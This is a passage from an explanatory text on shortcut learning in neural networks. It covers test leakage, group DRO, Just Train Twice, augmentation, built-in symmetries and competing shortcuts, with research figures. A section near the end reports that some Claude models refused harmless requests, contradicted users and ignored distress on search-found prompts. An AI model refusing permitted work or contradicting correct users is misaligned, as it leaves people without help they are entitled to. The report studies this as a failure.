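**Test leakage** occurs when test questions end up in the training data, making a model look more capable than it is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after the Alice question became public, and answered it correctly almost every time. It did much worse on an unpublished variant that asks how many brothers Alice has, given that Bob is her brother, she has some sisters, and he has some brothers. Nezhurina and colleagues reproduced this pattern by training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original question. Its accuracy rose from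 near zero to near 100% on most versions of the original but remained poor on the variant. Leakage could therefore explain Claude's results, but this experiment doesn't establish that it was the cause.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that reasoning models trained on a benchmark's training questions scored nearly as well as models trained on its test questions. It concludes that unseen questions of the same kind no longer show how well a model generalises. Questions altered to have a different structure are a stricter test.

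Some of the models' wrong answers are easier to defend as reasonable readings of the question than others. Someone who sees the altered surgeon riddle may suspect that the writer misremembered the original, and answer the original instead. The Alice question doesn't rule out half-siblings. But the friends question specifies that everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else, and the models still made errors.

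The best explanation for the errors on the Alice question seems to be that the models give too little weight to the fact that Alice is female. The question already calls her "she", but when Nezhurina and colleagues added the sentence "Alice is female", average accuracy rose, and Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2 72B improved on all four versions. An irrelevant sentence of the same length would have been a useful control, since any added text can change a model's answers.

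Discounting Alice does not fully explain the errors. Even with the extra sentence, GPT-4o was right almost every time when Alice had one or two sisters, but much less often when she had four or six. The size of the numbers may also have affected its answers, although four versions of the problem are too few to be sure.

The Alice test also includes only questions whose answer is one more than the number of sisters given. A model that had learned to always add one would pass every version, just as a model that always recommends driving would pass the car-wash question. Changing "Alice's brother" to "Alice's sister" would make the first model answer incorrectly, because each of Alice's sisters has only M sisters. Scoring both questions together would measure the model's selectivity.

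## What changes the features a learner relies on

A clearer prompt or longer reasoning can lead a trained model to use a detail it would otherwise discount. Developers usually have to change a model's training to change which features it relies on in general. They can retrain the last layer, use a learned activation function, change how much each example counts, edit or repeat examples, build constraints into the architecture, or use a larger model and more data. Most of these remedies work best when someone already knows which feature the model is misusing.

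### Giving the exceptions more weight

Suppose there are two equally common labels, and a cue agrees with the correct one on 95 of every 100 training examples. If each of the other five examples is given a weight of 19 in the loss, those five count as much as the other 95 combined (5 × 19 = 95). On the weighted data, a rule that uses only the cue scores 50% instead of 95%, no better than guessing, while a rule that detects the decisive feature with 94% accuracy still scores 94%.

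If exceptions to a cue make up a share q of the data, each exception needs (1 − q)/q times the weight of any other example to cancel the cue's predictive value. When q is 0.1%, that ratio is 999. In a training set of 10,000 examples, ten exceptions then carry half the total weight, and a large network can memorise them.

To set the weights, developers need a group label for every training example, which records its class and its cue. With the same labels they can use group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. During training, groups with high losses gain weight and the others lose it. Sagawa and colleagues compared this method with equal total weight for each group:

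| Task | Ordinary training: average / worst group | Equal weights: average / worst group | Group DRO: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and landbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| Celebrities' hair colour | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

In MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are a cue for contradiction. Giving the groups equal weight did not help on this task because some groups are harder to fit than others.

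Reweighting training examples has little effect once a network fits all of them, because multiplying a near-zero loss leaves it near zero. With the usual settings, group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with higher loss, had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on hair colour, the same as ordinary training. Adding a strong penalty on large parameters, which kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, raised this to 86.7%. The same penalty without group DRO gave only 37.8%.

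How much a remedy helps also depends on how strongly the cue and the label are correlated in training. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) tested several remedies on data that reversed the training correlation. On handwritten digits, the remedies brought no substantial gain when the cue and the label went together in up to 85% of training examples, but at 95% most raised the AUC by about 5 to 10 points. Results on chest X-rays were more variable.

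### Inferring the groups from early errors

Labelling every example by group is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, used the fact that networks tend to learn the easy cue first, so exceptions to it are more common among their early errors than in the training data as a whole. The method has three steps:

1. Train a network briefly in the ordinary way.
2. List the training examples that it gets wrong.
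3. Train a second network from the start, with extra copies of those examples.

On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training set but 19.1% of the list, which contained 87.5% of them. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. On the hair-colour task, it rose from 47.2% to 81.1%, but average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 88.0%. The mix of groups on the list mattered more than the particular images. When Liu and colleagues replaced each listed image with another from the same group, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell by only 0.7 points.

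The method still needs some group labels to choose how long the first network trains and how many copies to add. Choosing these by average accuracy on held-out images instead gave a worst-group accuracy of only 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on hair colour. But the labelled set can be small, and 119 images were enough for Waterbirds.

Later methods also depend on group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that every method in its comparison used group labels to select the final model, including those that train without them. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) finds that inferred group labels can be quite inaccurate as long as worst-group loss on held-out data guides the training.

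Labelled held-out images help most when the training set contains few exceptions. *ProME* (2026) compared retraining the last layer on these images with retraining it on balanced training images. The held-out images raised worst-group accuracy by 18.68 points more on Waterbirds, where the smallest training group has 56 images, but by only 1.83 points more on hair colour, where the smallest group has 1,387.

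### When balanced data makes things worse

Removing a cue's predictivity doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the decisive feature instead. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers to decide whether the sum of five numbers was odd. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd. They varied how often the shortcut gave the right answer in training, then tested each network on 2,048 sequences where it always gave the wrong one. The table shows the share of 30 training runs in which the network got every test sequence right at some point:

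| Network | Shortcut right 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| Two layers, two attention heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

For the one-layer network, balancing the data helped, as the usual advice would predict. For the two-layer network, it was the worst choice.

Chou and Hoang suggest that the larger network first learns the shortcut, after which the examples that fit it produce almost no gradient, so the exceptions dominate training and push the network towards the true rule. At 90%, the gradient from exceptions was about 17 times as large as the gradient from the other examples by the end of training in the two-layer network. The ratio was also about 9 in the one-layer network, which kept relying on the shortcut, so a large gradient from the exceptions is not enough. The evidence for this mechanism is correlational, and the team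 did not test group DRO or reweighting. The result still shows that the same training data can help one architecture and hinder another.

### Editing the examples

Another way to break a correlation is to add examples that contradict it. If a training set with two labels consists entirely of minimal pairs, each value of an unedited feature appears equally often with both labels, so no unedited feature predicts the label on its own. The kernel that learned 0.8s + 0.2c was trained on two examples. Reversing c and the label in each gives two more, and a kernel trained on all four learns exactly c.

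Data augmentation usually changes the cue and keeps the label. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that many ImageNet photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, and that networks use it as a cue. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. After ordinary retraining of the network's last layer, the drop was 25.4 points. When the team instead retrained that layer with watermarks added to random images, the drop was 5.8 points, and accuracy on unmarked images hardly changed. This method is effective and takes little compute, but people can use it only if they have already noticed the watermark and can imitate it.

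A method that finds the shortcut on its own requires less prior knowledge of it but can damage useful features. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) trains a "lens" that edits a small part of each image before classification. When the training images had a watermark that gave away the class, the lens raised accuracy on clean images from 52.4% to 61.0%. When there was no shortcut, it lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.1%. In a test with coloured dots, the best amount of editing was close to the share of the image that the dot covered, so it helps to know roughly how large the shortcut is.

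For language models, developers can also label a known flaw in the data instead of removing it. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, trained a model on politically slanted articles, each with a label describing its slant, then asked it for unbiased writing. The model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% when trained without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented only part of the decline. In a second experiment, on models agreeing with users' wrong sums, three of nine runs did not improve.

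### Repeating the examples that models learn slowly

Nguyen and colleagues found that repeating slowly learned images made image classifiers more accurate on their own training distribution. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues applied the same idea to language models in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026). They trained a small model with 70 million weights for a third of one pass through 262,000 maths problems and recorded its loss on each problem at five points. They then split the problems into two clusters by how their losses changed. When training larger models, they repeated the problems in the cluster with the higher average loss, which made up about 38% of the total.

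The controls repeated the same number of easy or randomly chosen problems. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks:

| Model | No repeats | Random problems | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 54.5% | 54.2% | 53.0% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 28.2% | 28.3% | 26.6% | 30.0% |

Extra training steps therefore don't explain the gain. Gemma 3-1B improved the most, from 17.3% to 20.5%. Phi-2, the largest model tested, at 2.7 billion weights, rose from 56.5% to 58.0%, though it lost 2.2 points on one benchmark. The team picked the final-pass checkpoint with the highest average on these same benchmarks, which makes small differences less certain.

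The idea of repeating hard problems came from an analysis of sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser that makes a model learn fast and slow features more evenly. Gangavarapu and colleagues proved that, in a simplified transformer, it slows the learning of every feature early in training, but slows the easiest ones proportionately most. When they used a version of it on Phi-2, training took over six times as long as with an ordinary optimiser, so repeating hard problems is a faster way to aim for the same effect.

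This remedy needs no group labels or knowledge of the shortcut, but it does not show which feature the models had discounted, if any. Some of the repeated problems may just involve harder maths, and in data with many wrong labels, the slowly learned examples would include the mislabelled ones.

### Built-in symmetries

A symmetry is a change to the input that leaves the correct answer the same. Developers can build a symmetry into a model's architecture so the model cannot learn any rule that violates it.

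In the mango example, suppose the shopper treats ripe colour, softness and fragrance as interchangeable, so that only the number of signs matters. A rule then only has to say whether mangoes with 0, 1, 2 or 3 signs are good, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 possible rules instead of 256. The five tasted mangoes include every number, so only one rule fits: a mango is good if it has at least two signs. If that rule is true, the shopper can correctly predict all three untasted kinds. If colour alone decides, the shopper will be wrong about two of them, and the five tasted mangoes won't reveal the error.

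A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in an image, which gives it a built-in symmetry of position. Transformers for images mostly lack this constraint and have to learn more from data. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, a large convolutional network trained only on ImageNet labels reached 80.9% accuracy, and three transformers trained only on those labels ranged from 75.9% to 81.1%. The convolutional network reached 83.3% after pretraining on a billion images, while the best transformer reached 88.5% after pretraining on 3.6 billion. The models also differ in size, training method and architecture, so this isn't a controlled test, but it shows that transformers can overtake a network with the built-in symmetry when they have enough data.

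A correct symmetry also does not stop a learner from relying on shortcuts that share it. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/32, a transformer, were almost equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but the watermark lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 26.7 points and ViT-B/32's by 8.7.

### Scale and broader pretraining

Pretraining can make a decisive feature more available. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks to tell dogs from cats using photographs in which colour was a shortcut. The network trained from scratch relied on colour, while the one pretrained on ImageNet relied on the animal. ImageNet contains many dogs and cats, so the pretrained network did not have to learn to recognise them from the biased photographs.

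Larger collections can also contain the same shortcut. CLIP-type models had learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. The watermark lowered their overall accuracy by only 4 or 5 points, but it still raised their accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in one of the collections used to train these models.

A larger network trained on the same data may keep its shortcuts. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) looked for shortcuts in the form of small sets of image frequencies that were enough for a network to recognise a class. ResNet-50, which has more capacity than ResNet-18, still had strong shortcuts for several classes, including zebras, airliners and container ships.

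*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied shortcuts that language models learn in post-training, when developers turn a model that predicts text into an assistant. Developers use many separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, and a model can learn to associate the behaviour with incidental wording. For example, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13.

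To find such errors, the team used a program that writes prompts with various combinations of properties, scores the responses, and then favours the properties of the prompts that caused the worst failures. The table shows how many of the 75 prompts it ended up with caused each kind of failure in three models from 2025:

| Inappropriate behaviour | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
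|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless request | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Contradicting the user | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| Answering with unnecessary code | 28% | 15% | 32% |
| Analysing the task and ignoring distress | 12% | 91% | 39% |

Opus, the most capable of the three, did much better on refusals and contradictions but not on the other two. Because the program searches for failures, these figures don't estimate how often failures occur in ordinary use. The models may also differ in their post-training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of scale. Tülu 3 is an open model with published training data, and Murray and colleagues traced many of its failures to patterns in that data. Many of the learned correlations persisted through later stages of post-training, including reinforcement learning.

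### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

Most tests of these remedies use data with a single known shortcut. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset with two. The task is to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture has a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each independently match the car in 95% of the training images, so both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of them. That is about 20 of the 8,000 training images reported in the paper's supplement.

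The table shows accuracy at the training frequencies, followed by the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when one or both cues are wrong:

| Training method | Average accuracy | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, both cues labelled | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO, only background labelled | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
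| Group DRO, only object labelled | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |

When the labels covered only the background, the network relied less on the background and more on the object. The reverse happened when they covered only the object. The team compares this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. Gradient starvation may explain this pattern, because in ordinary training each cue weakens the training signal for the other. Once reweighting makes one cue useless, the other still matches the label 95% of the time and has less competition. Partial labels still helped when both cues were wrong.

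Inferring the groups from early errors doesn't avoid the problem, because networks learn the two cues at different times. After one pass through the data, an ordinary network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of balanced validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, the figures were about equal. Just Train Twice therefore reduced reliance on the background and increased reliance on the object when its first network trained for one pass. Training that network for two passes had the opposite effect.

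The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Repainting the training images to discourage reliance on texture increased the watermark's effect on cartons from 30 to 36 points, but ImageNet has only 50 test images of cartons, so the increase amounts to three images. The watermark's effect on overall accuracy grew by only half a point.

Li and colleagues also proposed a remedy for several shortcuts at once. It trains a separate last layer for each kind of augmentation, and another classifier sets each layer's weight for a given image. On UrbanCars, this reduced the drop in accuracy when both cues were wrong to 5.9 points, and average accuracy was 96.7%. The method needs no group labels, but developers must know every type of shortcut in advance and be able to alter it.

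Adding a weak cue can also usefully reduce a model's reliance on a stronger one. *MiMu* (2025) found that models relied heavily on backgrounds and only weakly on watermarks. Models trained with both cues performed between those trained with either one alone, because the watermark replaced some of the background's influence.

### Does every remedy bring a new bias?

These results suggest that a remedy replaces one preference with another, so it helps only when the new preference suits the task. If that is right, each remedy should do harm in some cases, and several do. The lens that edits images reduces accuracy when there is no shortcut, group DRO reduces average accuracy, and balanced data kept the two-layer transformer from learning the sum. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) shows that regularisation against shortcuts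 can also suppress the features that determine the answer.

Remedies can rest on opposite assumptions about where shortcuts are. Networks trained from scratch often rely on shortcuts in their few strongest directions. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) looked at how fine-tuning had changed three language models' weights, and kept only the largest components of that change. On a collection of online comments, this reduced the gap between groups by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. The two findings don't conflict, because they concern different quantities, but a method designed for one case could easily fail in the other. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) similarly concludes that remedies aimed at particular layers have to suit the dataset and architecture.

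Watermark augmentation also adds a preference, which is to ignore watermarks. It had almost no downside because this preference suits nearly every photograph, but a model meant to identify the source of a picture would need the opposite preference. The label on an augmented image comes from the developer's assumption that the change doesn't affect the correct answer, so it isn't new evidence.

The objection that a learner with enough varied data needs no such choice has some force when the examples are newly collected. A real photograph of a waterbird in a forest, labelled by someone who looked at the bird, is evidence against the background rule and requires no new assumption about backgrounds. Likewise, a shopper who has tasted all eight kinds of mango has no untasted kind left to predict, and so needs no bias. Kang and colleagues' video models also made far fewer errors on new combinations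 of objects when they were trained on more combinations.

The objection fails in general because the number of feature combinations grows too fast. Thirty yes/no features give over a billion kinds of input, and someone has to decide which features to vary. More data from the same source can keep the same correlations, as the watermarked cartons show, and beyond a certain size it can favour a rule that exploits the training environments over a robust one. Even data in which a shortcut is useless may not lead a network to the right rule. The two-layer transformers were trained on a balanced set of 16,384 examples, out of 3.2 million possible sequences, and none of the 30 runs with two attention heads learned the sum.
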